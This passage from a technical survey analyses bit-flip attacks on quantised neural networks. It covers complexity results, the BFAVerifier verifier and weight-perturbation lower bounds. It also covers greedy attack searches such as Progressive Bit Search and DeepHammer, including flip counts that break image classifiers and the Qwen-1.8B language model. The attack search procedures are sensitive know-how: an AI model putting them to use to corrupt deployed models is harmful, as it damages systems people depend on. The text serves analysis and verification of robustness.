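Measuring the loss instead of accuracy doesn't help, because the final product stays at exactly 0 after any one flip. Gradients don't help either, because the slope of the loss is zero for all three weights. Neither method can rank one flip above another, and a model with billions of bits has too many pairs to test them all.

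Flips seem to act jointly in trained models too. Khalil and Hoque took the flips they had found in three language models and applied them one after another, measuring accuracy as they went. Accuracy stayed fairly stable after one or two flips, then collapsed to near zero by the fourth or fifth, so accuracy alone would have given a search little guidance at the start. Loss might have been a better guide, because it can rise for some time before the answers change.

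### When greedy search has a guarantee

The difference between these cases has a name. Let f(S) be the damage done by a flip set S, for instance the number of examples it breaks. The function f is submodular if

f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {e}) − f(T) whenever S ⊆ T and e is not in T.

Adding a flip e to a small set of flips does at least as much extra damage as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. The six-example network has this property if the search makes only flips that raise weights. Flip C breaks four examples on its own, two more after flip A, and none after both A and B.

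Greedy search has a guarantee when f is submodular and also monotone, meaning that an extra flip never reduces the damage. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that k greedy choices then do at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the most damage any k choices could do. Wolsey proved in 1982 that the number of choices greedy search needs to reach a fixed target is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. On the one-neuron network, that factor is at most 1 + ln n, so by Dinur and Steurer's theorem no polynomial-time method can guarantee much better.

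Neural networks don't generally have either property. The network with the hidden neuron violates submodularity because flipping b₆ in v does no damage alone but total damage after the flip in u. Without a limit on how much more damage a flip can do when combined with others than alone, the guarantee does not hold.

Monotonicity fails because one error can offset another. In the six-example network, after A and B have reduced accuracy to zero, also flipping the sign bit in A's weight changes that weight from 1 to −127 and raises accuracy to 50%. Rakin and colleagues' search occasionally flips a bit and later flips it back, which shows that in trained networks, too, the value of a flip depends on which other bits are flipped.

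The loss of monotonicity also makes exact search harder, because a set of flips that leaves the network working may contain a subset that makes it fail. This can happen when some flips in the larger set cancel out the effects of others. If extra flips could only do more damage, one test showing that a large set is harmless would rule out all of its subsets at once.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) examines monotonicity in a related problem, the search for small circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves. One circuit in the paper breaks when it loses any one of its three components but still works without a certain pair of them. The paper proves that if adding components never breaks a working circuit, a single pass that tries to remove each component in turn ends with a circuit that contains no smaller working circuit.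 Without that condition, a component that was essential early in the pass may become dispensable after others are removed.

Likewise, trimming a set of 50 flips in a single pass may not leave an irreducible set. To guarantee one, the pass must be repeated until it removes nothing, which can take up to 1,275 accuracy measurements instead of 50.

Hadad and colleagues also use hitting sets to obtain lower bounds on circuit size. They collect small groups of components such that every working circuit must contain at least one member of each group. Every working circuit is therefore a hitting set for these groups, and none can be smaller than the smallest hitting set. In their experiments on small image networks, some circuits matched this bound, which proves that they were the smallest possible.

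A version for bit flips would look for groups of bits from which every failing flip set must include at least one. If failure were monotone, we could confirm such a group by flipping every bit outside it and checking that the network still worked. But a network would probably stop working with nearly all its bits flipped, and even if it didn't, the flips might have cancelled out, so some of them alone could still cause failure. Lower bounds for bit flips therefore need other methods, and the exact tools that provide them work only on small networks.

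### Published results on removing neurons

The hardness in the reduction above comes from the number of examples. With one neuron and one example, the problem is easy because the best flips are those that change the sum most. In deeper networks, finding a small damaging set can be hard even for one example.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove this for neurons instead of bits. They show that it is NP-complete to decide whether removing at most u neurons from a multi-layer perceptron (a plain network of fully connected layers) can change its output on a given input. The problem remains hard when parameterized by u together with the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, and its largest weight and bias, so making the network shallow doesn't make the problem easy.

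Adolfi and colleagues also conclude that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within any constant factor of the minimum, unless two parameterised complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal. They use reductions from two graph problems, clique and dominating set. The problem is equally hard when neurons are fixed at a chosen value instead of removed.

The opposite question is whether a network can withstand every removal of at most k neurons from a given list. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this question is coNP-complete for a single input. A "no" answer can be proved with one removal that changes the output, which is quick to check, but a "yes" answer is not expected to have a quickly checkable proof in general. For the same reason, upper bounds on the smallest number of bit flips are much easier to prove than lower bounds.

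The robustness question becomes tractable when the list is short. A list of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and a program can try them all. Likewise, an exhaustive search over 20 shortlisted bits finds the minimum for those bits, but this is only an upper bound on the minimum for the whole network.

*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) defines a vital set as a set of neurons that shares at least one neuron with every sub-circuit capable of the original circuit's behaviour. A minimum vital set is therefore a minimum hitting set for those sub-circuits. Redundancy increases the number of sub-circuits the set must hit.

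These theorems don't directly cover bit flips. Removing a neuron removes its entire output, whereas a flip changes one weight by an amount that depends on the bit's position. The theorems do show that closely related problems have the same kind of difficulty, and that it doesn't depend on the artificial evaluation set used in the one-neuron reduction.

### What is proved about uncertain weights

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies a problem closer to memory faults, in which the weights can vary. Given an interval around each weight's intended value, a set of allowed inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, the problem is to decide whether some choice of weights within the intervals and some allowed input produce an unsafe output.

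Wurm proves that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. ∃ℝ-complete problems are at least as hard as any problem in NP, and most researchers expect them to be harder. The result holds even for networks whose neurons only add up their weighted inputs, with no ReLU or other nonlinear step. When the weights of such a network are fixed, the usual verification questions are easy because the output is a linear function of the input.

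The problem becomes harder when the weights are unknown because the network can then multiply two unknowns, a weight and a signal that depends on another weight in an earlier layer. A fixed weight only multiplies a signal by a constant. Wurm's proof uses products of unknowns to encode equations of the form x · y = 1, and constraints on the outputs to encode x + y = z. Deciding whether a system of these equations has a solution, with each variable confined to a given interval, is already ∃ℝ-complete.

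The hardness proof applies when each weight has its own interval, no weight appears on more than two connections, and the unsafe region is a set of linear equations on the outputs. The intervals can shrink as any fixed power of one over the number of weights, so tighter tolerances don't make the problem easier. The same result holds with ReLU neurons. For ReLU networks, Wurm also shows that the safety question, whether every allowed choice of weights and input gives a safe output, is complete for the complementary class ∀ℝ.

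The proof needs some weights to appear on two connections. This is realistic for convolutional networks, which apply the same stored weight at many places in an image. Wurm leaves open the case where every weight appears on only one connection and the case where exactly one weight is uncertain.

The abstract describes varying the weights as the fault model of bit-flip attacks, but the theorem's problem differs from the search for a minimum flip set. In the theorem's problem, the weights vary continuously, the number of weights that change is neither limited nor minimised, and one unsafe input is enough. A bit flip moves a weight to one of a few fixed values, and the flip problem with a fixed evaluation set is in NP, as shown above, so it can't be ∃ℝ-complete unless NP = ∃ℝ.

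Wurm does count changes in a separate problem about repairing networks, which is to decide whether changing at most k weights can make a network meet a specification on every input in some region. If each changed weight must take its new value from a finite list, Wurm places the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP that covers questions of the form "is there a change that works for all inputs?" An attack has the same form if its specification is that the network outputs a chosen wrong label throughout the region. But membership in Σ₂ᵖ only puts an upper bound on the problem's difficulty. Wurm conjectures but doesn't prove that the problem is as hard as any in that class. The limit k also applies to weights, not bits, so several flips in one weight would count as one change.

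### The limit of worst-case results

All these theorems are worst-case results, showing that no fast algorithm can be right about every network, given standard assumptions. The networks a fast algorithm fails on may look nothing like trained ones. The one-neuron network, for example, has no training data, and all its weights are 0. A trained network might have a regular structure that makes its minimum flip set easy to find.

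Adolfi and colleagues consider this possibility for circuits and suggest that redundancy, for example, might make real networks easier to analyse. But they think the evidence so far points the other way, since current methods for finding circuits often give conflicting results or return circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. That evidence doesn't readily apply to bit flips, where it is simple to check that a set of flips works and the open question is whether a smaller one exists.

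Some evidence also suggests that hard cases are not confined to a few peculiar choices of weights. Wurm describes a 2026 result by Mojtaba Soltanalian on an exact question about a ReLU network's behaviour over a range of inputs. Under a standard assumption, no algorithm that always answers correctly has a polynomial expected running time, even when a small random error is added to every weight and bias. The question is again about inputs rather than flips, and a hard network with random errors added is still not a trained network.

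The search may be easy for a particular trained model. Some language models fail after one well-chosen flip, and finding such a flip proves that the minimum is one, because the undamaged model works. A greedy search may also find a minimum flip set without anyone being able to prove that no smaller set exists. The 13 flips in ResNet-18 could be such a set, and NP-completeness is not evidence for or against this.

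## Exact answers for small networks: BFAVerifier and lower bounds

For a small enough network, a computer can prove that no single bit flip changes the answer on a given input. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, do this with BFAVerifier, which they present as the first sound and complete verifier of bit-flip attacks on quantised networks. A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true, and complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample.

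### The property BFAVerifier checks

BFAVerifier takes a network and a region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given image by at most r in any pixel, and checks whether the network assigns the same class to every input in the region after every allowed set of flips. The general definition allows flips in up to m parameters, with at most n bits in each, where a parameter is a weight or a bias (a constant that a neuron adds to its sum). BFAVerifier works only with m = 1, so n = 4 allows up to four flips, all in the same parameter.

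A proof with n = 1 shows that changing the answer takes at least two flips. Raising n to 4 doesn't improve this lower bound, because two flips in different weights might still be enough. For example, the earlier network with weights u and v passes the check for single flips, but one flip in each breaks it. A proof with n = 4 still shows that a successful flip set must involve at least two parameters, or at least five bits in a single parameter.

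BFAVerifier's guarantee covers a region of inputs, whereas the failure threshold τ applies to accuracy over a whole evaluation set. A counterexample may be a flip that changes the answer on one image and leaves accuracy almost unchanged, so it gives no upper bound on the size of the minimum flip set. Proofs are more useful because they can be combined across images. Suppose BFAVerifier proves, for each of 1,200 correctly classified images in a 10,000-image test set, that no single flip changes the answer. Accuracy after any single flip is then at least 12%, even if the network misclassifies the other 8,800 images, so no single flip can lower it to 11%.

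### From one weight to an interval

An 8-bit weight can be altered in eight ways by flipping one bit and in 162 ways by flipping up to four. The simplest way to check these alterations is to build each altered network and run an ordinary verifier on it. BFAVerifier saves time by treating all the altered values of one weight together, replacing the weight with a symbol that can take any value in an interval containing them.

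Zhang and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. The network has 4-bit weights, two hidden neurons and two classes. On the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons output 0 and 1, and the first class gets a score of 0. The second class's score equals one weight, which is stored as the integer −1 with a step size of 1/7. That score is about −0.14, so the network predicts the first class.

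The integer −1 is 1111 in 4-bit two's complement, and flipping one bit gives 7, −5, −3 or −2. The interval from −5 to 7 contains all four values, but over that interval the second class's score can range from −0.71 to 1. Since that range extends above 0, the result is "unknown".

BFAVerifier then splits the values by sign. For the interval from −5 to −2, the score lies between −0.71 and −0.29, so the network still predicts the first class. This one calculation proves three flips harmless. The positive interval contains only 7, which gives a score of 1, so this flip changes the prediction. This stage can return only "proved" or "unknown", so it passes the weight on to the final, exact stage.

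In this example the split works because it removes the gap between −1 and 6, where no flipped value lies. Splitting also tightens the estimates in deeper networks. Suppose an input x and a weight can each lie between −1 and 1. At x = 0 their product is always 0, but the range between the tightest pair of straight lines enclosing all possible products is −1 to 1 there. If the weight lies between 0 and 1, that range shrinks to −0.5 to 0.5, and the same is true if it lies between −1 and 0.

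### Bounds through the layers

BFAVerifier carries the interval through the rest of the network with SymPoly, which extends DeepPoly, a method for fixed weights. For each neuron, SymPoly keeps a lower and an upper bound on its value, both written as linear formulas in terms of earlier neurons. Substituting the earlier neurons' bounds into these formulas, layer by layer, gives bounds that depend only on the inputs. If these bounds show that the expected class always scores highest, no value in the interval can change the predicted class.

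SymPoly's bounds can be too loose to prove a true statement. If the sum x in a ReLU neuron can range from −2 to 4, SymPoly uses the line (2/3)(x + 2) as the upper bound on the neuron's output. At x = 0, this line allows an output of 1.33, although the neuron outputs 0. Such errors can build up over several layers.

When the result for an interval is "unknown", BFAVerifier splits the interval at its midpoint and shrinks each half to fit the values that flips can produce. For the 8-bit weight +5, one flip gives 1, 4, 7, 13, 21, 37, 69 or −123. The positive interval runs from 1 to 69, and its two halves shrink to 1–21 and 37–69. BFAVerifier keeps halving until it has cleared every piece or reaches a single value it cannot clear.

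### The exact stage

The parameters that remain go into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. In the small example, the attacked weight becomes

w = −1 + 8a − 4b − 2c − d, with a + b + c + d = 1

where a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1. Setting a to 1 selects the sign-bit flip, which gives 7, and the other three select −5, −3 and −2. More variables of this kind record whether each ReLU neuron is on or off, which replaces the loose straight-line bounds with an exact description. A last constraint requires a wrong class to win.

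A standard solver then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution it finds describes a flip and an input that together change the network's answer. If it proves that no solution exists, the network is safe against every allowed flip in the region. Only an exact search can prove this. Solving integer programs approximately can handle larger networks but yields only upper bounds. Because the exact search can take exponential time, BFAVerifier first uses the faster bounds to prove as many parameters safe as it can.

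### Tasks solved and running times

Zhang and colleagues tested networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. For each MNIST network they chose 20 images and set r to 0, 2 and 4, probably in steps of pixel brightness out of 255. At r = 0 the region is a single image. They allowed one, two or four flips in any one parameter and limited each task to one hour.

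BFAVerifier solved all 2,160 tasks on 12 small MNIST networks with 8,280 to 52,460 parameters. Zhang and colleagues write that it verified the absence of attacks in every task, but their detailed results include many counterexamples. The table first gives the results on these networks for 8-bit weights, r = 0 and one flip, then the results on other networks over all the settings tested.

| Networks | Tasks | Proved safe | Counterexample | Timed out |
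|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small MNIST networks, one flip, single images | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| MNIST, 3 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

The paper's table lists 360 solved tasks for the network with three layers of 100 neurons, but the separate counts add up to 326 solved and 34 timed out.

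The six small networks differ sharply in how well they withstand a single bit flip. In the networks with three layers of 50 neurons and five layers of 30, no single flip could change the network's answer on any of the 20 images. In the network with five layers of 50, every image had a flip that did. That network is the largest of the six, although Zhang and colleagues observe that larger networks appear more robust. The counterexamples don't show whether the same flip changes the answer for many images or each image requires a different one.

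For the network with three layers of 50 neurons, the first stage took an average of 204 seconds per image and the exact stage less than a second. If enough of the test images are as easy as the 20 tested, proving 1,200 of them safe would take about 68 hours on one graphics processor and establish a lower bound of two flips for a threshold of 11%. Zhang and colleagues didn't attempt this, and their 20 images may be unusually easy, since they used only regions in which the undamaged network's answer was stable.

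On ACAS Xu, BFAVerifier checked properties such as whether the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. In most tasks, changing a single parameter could break the property. Sixteen of the 18 time-outs involved one property, which requires the network to report no conflict when the other aircraft is far away. Without midpoint cuts, 25 tasks timed out.

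All 88 time-outs on the two MNIST networks with 100 neurons per layer came at r = 4, the largest region. For single images, BFAVerifier proved almost every task, including all 40 with 4-bit weights and a limit of four flips. Four flips can change every bit of a 4-bit weight, so no change to any one stored weight or bias could alter the network's answer on those images. When Zhang and colleagues extended the time limit to four hours, BFAVerifier solved more of the unfinished tasks, and most of the additional results were proofs.

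### Comparison with enumeration

Zhang and colleagues compared the first stage with enumeration on up to 100 sampled weights and 100 sampled biases per layer in 28 networks. The networks had 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, and the largest had about 6 million parameters. For 8-bit weights, enumeration took about 488 hours of GPU time and BFAVerifier's first stage took about 15. For 4-bit weights, which have fewer possible flips, enumeration took 73 hours and the first stage took 14.

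In this test, the faster method cleared every parameter that enumeration cleared, and a few more. For 8-bit weights, it cleared between 95% and 99% of the sampled parameters, depending on the region and the number of flips. These tests left most parameters unchecked and omitted the exact stage, so they don't prove the largest networks safe. BFAVerifier has complete results only for networks with up to 500 hidden neurons.

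Because flips can act jointly, a search for pairs must include the parameters that were cleared individually. Zhang and colleagues note that extending the method to two parameters would require checking every pair. The network with three layers of 50 neurons has 47,360 parameters and about 1.1 billion pairs. At the first stage's 4.3 milliseconds per parameter, checking each pair once would take about 56 days per image. The bounds would also be looser with two uncertain weights, so more pairs would need the exact stage.

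### Lower bounds on the size of a weight change

Another way to get a lower bound is to work out how far the weights must move before an answer changes. If the total change must be at least R, and each flip can contribute only a limited amount, reaching R takes some minimum number of flips. Evans and Tanner (2026) derive two results about R in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*. They mainly measure a change by its Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight.

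Their first result is exact but applies to one layer at a time. Let z be the list of signals entering the layer for one input, and let d be the change in the layer's sums that would produce a chosen set of new class scores. The smallest change to the layer's weights that achieves this is

ΔW = d zᵀ / ‖z‖², with size ‖d‖ / ‖z‖

where ‖z‖ is the Euclidean size of z. Strong incoming signals make a layer easier to disrupt, because the same change in a weight then has a larger effect.

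Finding d requires working backwards from the class scores through all the later layers, so the theorem requires those layers to be invertible near their current values. Pooling breaks this condition because it merges several signals into one, and ReLU neurons that output 0 can break it too. The formula then gives at best an upper bound on the smallest change. The result also applies only to one chosen set of new scores, and other scores that change the class might need a smaller change.

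Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network with invertible neurons. It gave a minimum weight change of size 0.104 for the fourth layer. When they trained that layer to change the answer while keeping the weight change small, a change of 0.110 succeeded and one of 0.090 didn't.

The smallest change in this sense may need many flips. Suppose the signals entering the last layer are 3 and 4, and the right class leads by 2. The formula moves four weights by 0.12 or 0.16 each, for an overall size of 0.28. With a step size of 0.01, this takes at least four flips, since each weight needs at least one. But flipping b₆ in a single weight can raise that weight by 0.64. If the weight connects the signal of 4 to the wrong class, the wrong class gains 2.56 and wins. This change takes only one flip, even though it is more than twice as large.

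### From a Lipschitz bound to a number of flips

The second result is a lower bound that covers changes in several layers at once and any architecture. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the class scores can change per unit of change in the weights. If the right class leads by a margin γ, then a change Δθ that alters the answer must satisfy

‖Δθ‖ ≥ γ / (√2 · L)

For one image given to a ResNet-18, Evans and Tanner report a margin of 2.55 and a Lipschitz constant of about 564, which gives a lower bound of 0.0032 on the size of a weight change that can switch the network's answer. They then set more and more of the smallest weights to zero. The answer stayed the same after a change of size 0.073 and switched at 0.091, about 29 times the bound.

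They call the resulting threshold provable under their assumptions, but they estimated L from the slopes at the current weights. If the slopes are larger at the weight values a bit flip can produce, the true bound is smaller.

Even if 0.0032 were a proven minimum, it would not give a useful number of flips. Let c be the largest change that one flip can make. If k flips are in different weights, their total size is at most c√k, so

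k ≥ (R / c)²

Suppose this ResNet-18 had 8-bit weights and a layer whose largest weight was 0.5. A sign-bit flip there would change a weight by about 0.5, which is nearly 160 times the bound. Even flipping the lowest bit would change it by 0.0039, which is still above the bound. The formula then shows only that at least one flip is needed, which is true of any working network. It would prove that one flip isn't enough only if R exceeded c.

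The theorem also holds when we measure a change by the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, which suits bit flips better. For k flips in different weights, this sum is at most k·c, so k ≥ γ / (L₁·c), where L₁ is the Lipschitz constant for this measure. L₁ reflects the effect of the single most influential weight rather than a coordinated change in all of them, so the bound could be much stronger. We don't know how much stronger, because Evans and Tanner's experiments use only the Euclidean measure. Either bound covers only one input, but proofs for many inputs could again be combined into a bound for accuracy.

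### The gap to larger models

The largest network for which Zhang and colleagues report complete results has 129,900 parameters. The ResNet-18 that Rakin and colleagues broke with 13 flips has about 90 times as many. Llama-3-8B, one of the language models attacked in *BitHydra* (2025), has more than 60,000 times as many.

BFAVerifier's first stage took about 6 milliseconds per parameter to check a single image on networks with 100 neurons per layer. At that rate, checking single flips in 8 billion weights would take about a year and a half for one input. The real time would be far longer, because each check would have to compute bounds through a much larger network. Language models also contain attention layers, which multiply activations by each other, and Zhang and colleagues provide no bounds for these layers.

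Evans and Tanner apply their theory to Phi-2, a language model with 32 layers, by replacing the exact inverse with a linear approximation. They find results that suggest later layers are more sensitive than earlier ones, but they describe this as sensitivity analysis rather than a formal certificate. Neither method has produced a proof that a language model needs more than one flip to fail.

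## Greedy search on image classifiers: Progressive Bit Search

For networks the size of ResNet-18, researchers rely on approximate searches. Many of these build on Progressive Bit Search, a greedy search that Rakin and colleagues introduced in 2019. It normally flips one bit per round. In each round, it uses gradients to narrow the millions of possible flips to one candidate per layer, then tests each candidate by running the network.

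### One round of the search

Each round begins with a forward pass, which runs the network on the sample of 128 or 256 images and computes the loss. A backward pass then computes the slope of the loss for every weight bit. The target is the undamaged network's answers, presumably just the predicted classes. If the target were its full list of probabilities, the usual cross-entropy loss would start at its minimum, so every slope would be zero and the search could not rank any bits in the first round.

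The next step rules out flips in the wrong direction, meaning those that should lower the loss. Rakin and colleagues set out the rule as a truth table:

| Stored bit | Slope of the loss | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | positive | flip to 1 |
| 0 | negative | leave alone |
| 1 | positive | leave alone |
| 1 | negative | flip to 0 |

Suppose a layer with a step size of 0.01 contains two weights, both stored as +5. The loss has a slope of −0.5 for the first weight and +0.8 for the second, so the slope for b₇ is +0.64 in the first weight and −1.02 in the second. The second weight's b₇ has the steeper slope, but it is 0, and flipping it would lower the weight. The table rules out that flip because the loss increases only when this weight rises. The second weight's b₆ has a slope of +0.51 and is allowed, but the first weight's b₇ has a steeper slope, so it becomes the layer's candidate.

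The published formulas rank the bits by the size of their slopes before applying the table. Taken literally, they would select the second weight's b₇, whose flip the table rules out, and leave the layer without a candidate for that round. Ruling out the wrong-way flips before ranking avoids this.

The search then flips the candidate bit in one layer, runs the network on the same images, records the loss and restores the bit. After doing this for every layer, it permanently flips the bit that gave the highest loss. This flip changes the slopes, so the next round recomputes them.

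### Cost per flip

Each round takes one forward and one backward pass to compute the slopes, plus one forward pass per layer to test the candidate flips. ResNet-18 has 21 layers with weights, counting those on its shortcut connections. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, each flip takes the equivalent of 24 forward passes, and 13 flips take 312.

Testing every bit instead would take 93.5 million forward passes per flip, about 3.9 million times as many as Progressive Bit Search uses. At a tenth of a second per pass, Progressive Bit Search finds a flip in 2.4 seconds, while testing every bit would take 108 days. The 50,000 ImageNet test images fill about 195 batches of 256, so measuring accuracy to check whether the network has failed takes about eight times as much computation as finding the next flip.

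Progressive Bit Search achieves this speed because it actually tests only 21 of the 93.5 million possible flips in each round. The slopes are only rough guides, so it can miss even the best single flip. Even with a perfect ranking, a greedy search can miss the minimum, as in the example with rows and columns.

*Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) adds that when no single flip raises the loss, the search runs again with combinations of two or more flips. This can help if the slopes identify the right bits. In the earlier example with the hidden neuron, every slope is zero, so the search would find the damaging pair only by luck.

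### Results on ImageNet

Rakin and colleagues summarise their best-known result as a fall in ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% after 13 flips. The 69.8% is the network's accuracy before quantisation. The 8-bit version they attacked starts at 69.5%, and the attack took 13 flips to bring it below 0.2%.

The same search needed 17 flips for AlexNet, an older classifier with 489 million weight bits, and 11 each for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. All these counts are medians of five trials. The best ResNet-18 trial may therefore have taken fewer than the median of 13 flips, which would give a tighter upper bound on the minimum number needed.

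Flips in some layers lower accuracy much more than flips in others. On VGG16, a 16-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, the search needed 15 flips to lower accuracy to 10% when it could choose bits from any layer, and nine of those flips were in the first six layers. Twenty flips in the first layer alone lowered accuracy to 10.06%, while 20 in the last layer alone left it at 84.61%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that an error in an early layer grows as it passes through the later ones, but they also note that flips in ResNets tend to be spread more evenly across layers.

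### How far the trials disagree

Rakin and colleagues publish the results of all five CIFAR-10 trials for each network. The table gives the number of flips each trial needed to bring accuracy below 11%, sorted from smallest to largest.

| Network | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 7, 10, 10, 12, 17 | 8, 8, 11, 12, 13 | 7, 7, 7, 8, 12 |
| ResNet-32 | 8, 9, 12, 13, 31 | 9, 10, 12, 14, 23 | 10, 12, 14, 14, 17 |
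| ResNet-44 | 6, 10, 11, 13, 22 | 13, 13, 15, 16, 17 | 14, 14, 15, 16, 50 |
| ResNet-56 | 16, 17, 18, 22, 22 | 16, 16, 17, 20, 21 | 9, 21, 21, 23, 24 |

The trials for a given network differ only in the random sample of images used to compute the loss. For the 8-bit ResNet-44, one sample led to a failing set of six flips and another to a set of 22. The minimum is therefore at most six, and the four trials that found larger sets exceeded it by at least 4, 5, 7 and 16 flips.

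Only 18 of the table's 60 trials matched the best result for their network, so the other 42 certainly missed the minimum number of flips. The 18 may have missed it too, since nothing in the table shows that any network needs more than one flip.

It is also unknown whether the sets are irreducible. The last flip in each set was necessary, because accuracy was still at least 11% without it, but a later flip may have made an earlier one unnecessary. Rakin and colleagues don't report trying to remove any flips. Checking the set of six would take five more accuracy measurements.

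In one trial on the 4-bit ResNet-56, the search made 23 flips but changed only 21 bits, because it undid one of its earlier flips. A greedy search can correct a bad choice this way, but it helped little here, since another trial on the same network needed only nine flips.

These counts vary too much between trials to be a good measure of which network is more robust. Among the 8-bit networks, ResNet-20 has the lowest median, at 10 flips, so it looks the weakest by that measure, but the best single trial took 6 flips, on ResNet-44. Lower precision seems to protect ResNet-44, whose best trials took 6, 13 and 14 flips at 8, 6 and 4 bits, but the corresponding numbers for ResNet-56 are 16, 16 and 9. Rakin and colleagues find no obvious relation between precision and the number of flips. They suggest that larger ResNets need fewer flips on ImageNet, but their evidence is a fall in the median from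 13 to 11, which is small compared with the differences between trials on CIFAR-10.

Because each run takes little compute, the easiest way to improve the upper bound is to repeat the search with new samples and keep the smallest set of flips that makes the network fail. A single run of the 8-bit ResNet-44 search had a four-in-five chance of finding a set of 10 or more flips.

### Searching only the bits that a memory can flip

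Progressive Bit Search assumes that any weight bit can flip. *DeepHammer* adapts it to a memory in which only certain positions can flip, each in one direction. The adapted search takes several top-ranked bits from each layer instead of one, tests them all, and ranks them by how much each lowers accuracy. It then goes down the list from the most damaging flip, skipping any the memory cannot make, and recomputes the slopes after each flip. The search takes about two minutes to produce a complete flip set.

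The search also allows at most one flip in each 4,096-byte block of weights, so it may be able to flip either of two bits but not both. The size of a failing set found under these rules is still an upper bound on the fewest flips needed without them. The per-block limit matters most for small networks. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 one-byte weights, which fill only 66 blocks, while VGG-16 fills more than 33,000.

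*DeepHammer* gives results for 12 combinations of network and dataset, and the smallest flip sets found range from 2 to 24 bits:

| Dataset | Flips needed |
|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | LeNet 3 |
| Google Speech Commands | VGG-11 5, VGG-13 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 3, AlexNet 5, VGG-16 13, ResNet-20 21 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 2, SqueezeNet 18, ResNet-34 23, ResNet-50 23, ResNet-18 24 |

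The restriction seems to add very few flips for ResNet-20, which needed 21 with it and 20 without. But both counts come from greedy searches, so the true minimums may differ by another amount.

Another experiment in *DeepHammer* shows that both counts are probably too high. The damaged networks put almost all inputs into one class instead of classifying them at random, and the class seemed to depend on the images used to compute the slopes. When the sample contained only images from one class, 18 flips made ResNet-20 assign 99.63% of the test images to that class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so at most 1,037 of the 10,000 classifications could be correct, an accuracy of 10.37%. If this was the same trained network, 18 permitted flips were enough to make it fail, so the minimum is at most 18 with or without the restriction.

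For the three larger ResNets on ImageNet, the restricted search needed about twice as many bit flips as the medians that Rakin and colleagues report for the unrestricted search. The restriction may explain the difference, but the two papers prepared their networks separately, and a single greedy search can easily be off by a factor of two.

Reducing the number of flippable positions had a clearer effect. With about 600,000 flippable positions in the memory, the search needed five flips for AlexNet and three for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. With 3,344 positions, it needed seven and six, and it no longer reached its target on VGG-16 or ResNet-20.

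VGG-16 has many separate sets of bit flips that make it fail. *DeepHammer* lists three, with 13, 18 and 20 flips, and they have no bit in common. In a test without the memory restriction, the search ran for ten rounds, each excluding the bits found in earlier rounds. The later rounds did about as much damage as the first. A search can therefore succeed without finding any particular set, which helps to explain why a method that tests so few flips works.

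*DeepHammer* reports that flipping bits beyond a chosen set sometimes reduced the damage. This is direct evidence from trained networks that damage is not monotone in the set of flipped bits.

Two flips reduced the accuracy of MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier, from 72.01% to 0.19%, so the minimum is either one or two. Testing each flip on its own would settle which, and this is feasible. The network has 2.1 million weights, or 16.8 million bits, according to *DeepHammer*. If failure means accuracy of 0.2% or less, each test can stop once the network has classified 101 of the 50,000 test images correctly. After a harmless flip, that would typically take about 140 images. Checking all the bits would take about 2.4 billion image classifications, or five and a half days at 5,000 images a second.

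### Sign-bit flips in a language model

Running the same search on a language model takes much more memory, because the backward pass has to store a gradient for every weight. In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that computing gradients for Llama-3-8B takes about 68 GB: 16 GB for the weights, 32 GB for the gradients and 20 GB for intermediate values. Das and colleagues call repeated gradient calculations impractical for the largest models. But the 68 GB estimate assumes batches of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, and smaller batches need less memory. Guo and colleagues used one text at a time and computed the gradients of a 14.8-billion-parameter model in 67 seconds on one 80 GB graphics processor.

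An early test suggested that language models might resist the method. In *How Vulnerable are Large Language Models (LLMs) against Adversarial Bit-Flip Attacks?*, Almalky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied two attacks designed for image classifiers to language models, including the gradient-based bit search. According to Guo and colleagues, that search targeted Qwen-1.8B, a language model with 1.8 billion weights stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and B(W) contained only the sign bit of each weight. After 500 flips, accuracy on SST-2 was still 94%.

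The restriction to sign bits probably explains much of this result. In the earlier 8-bit example, flipping the sign bit turned 0.05 into −1.23, but in floating point it gives only −0.05, so the search cannot enlarge a small weight.

Guo and colleagues ran their own version of the 2019 search on Qwen-1.8B without the sign-bit restriction. When any bit could flip, the program stopped with a numerical error after four flips, with accuracy at 73%. When they allowed only flips that kept each weight within its layer's original range, 13 flips reduced accuracy to 1%. The 500 harmless flips are therefore weak evidence that the model is robust, since 13 flips are enough to make it fail when the search isn't limited to sign bits.

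## Relaxing the bits to continuous values: integer programming with ADMM

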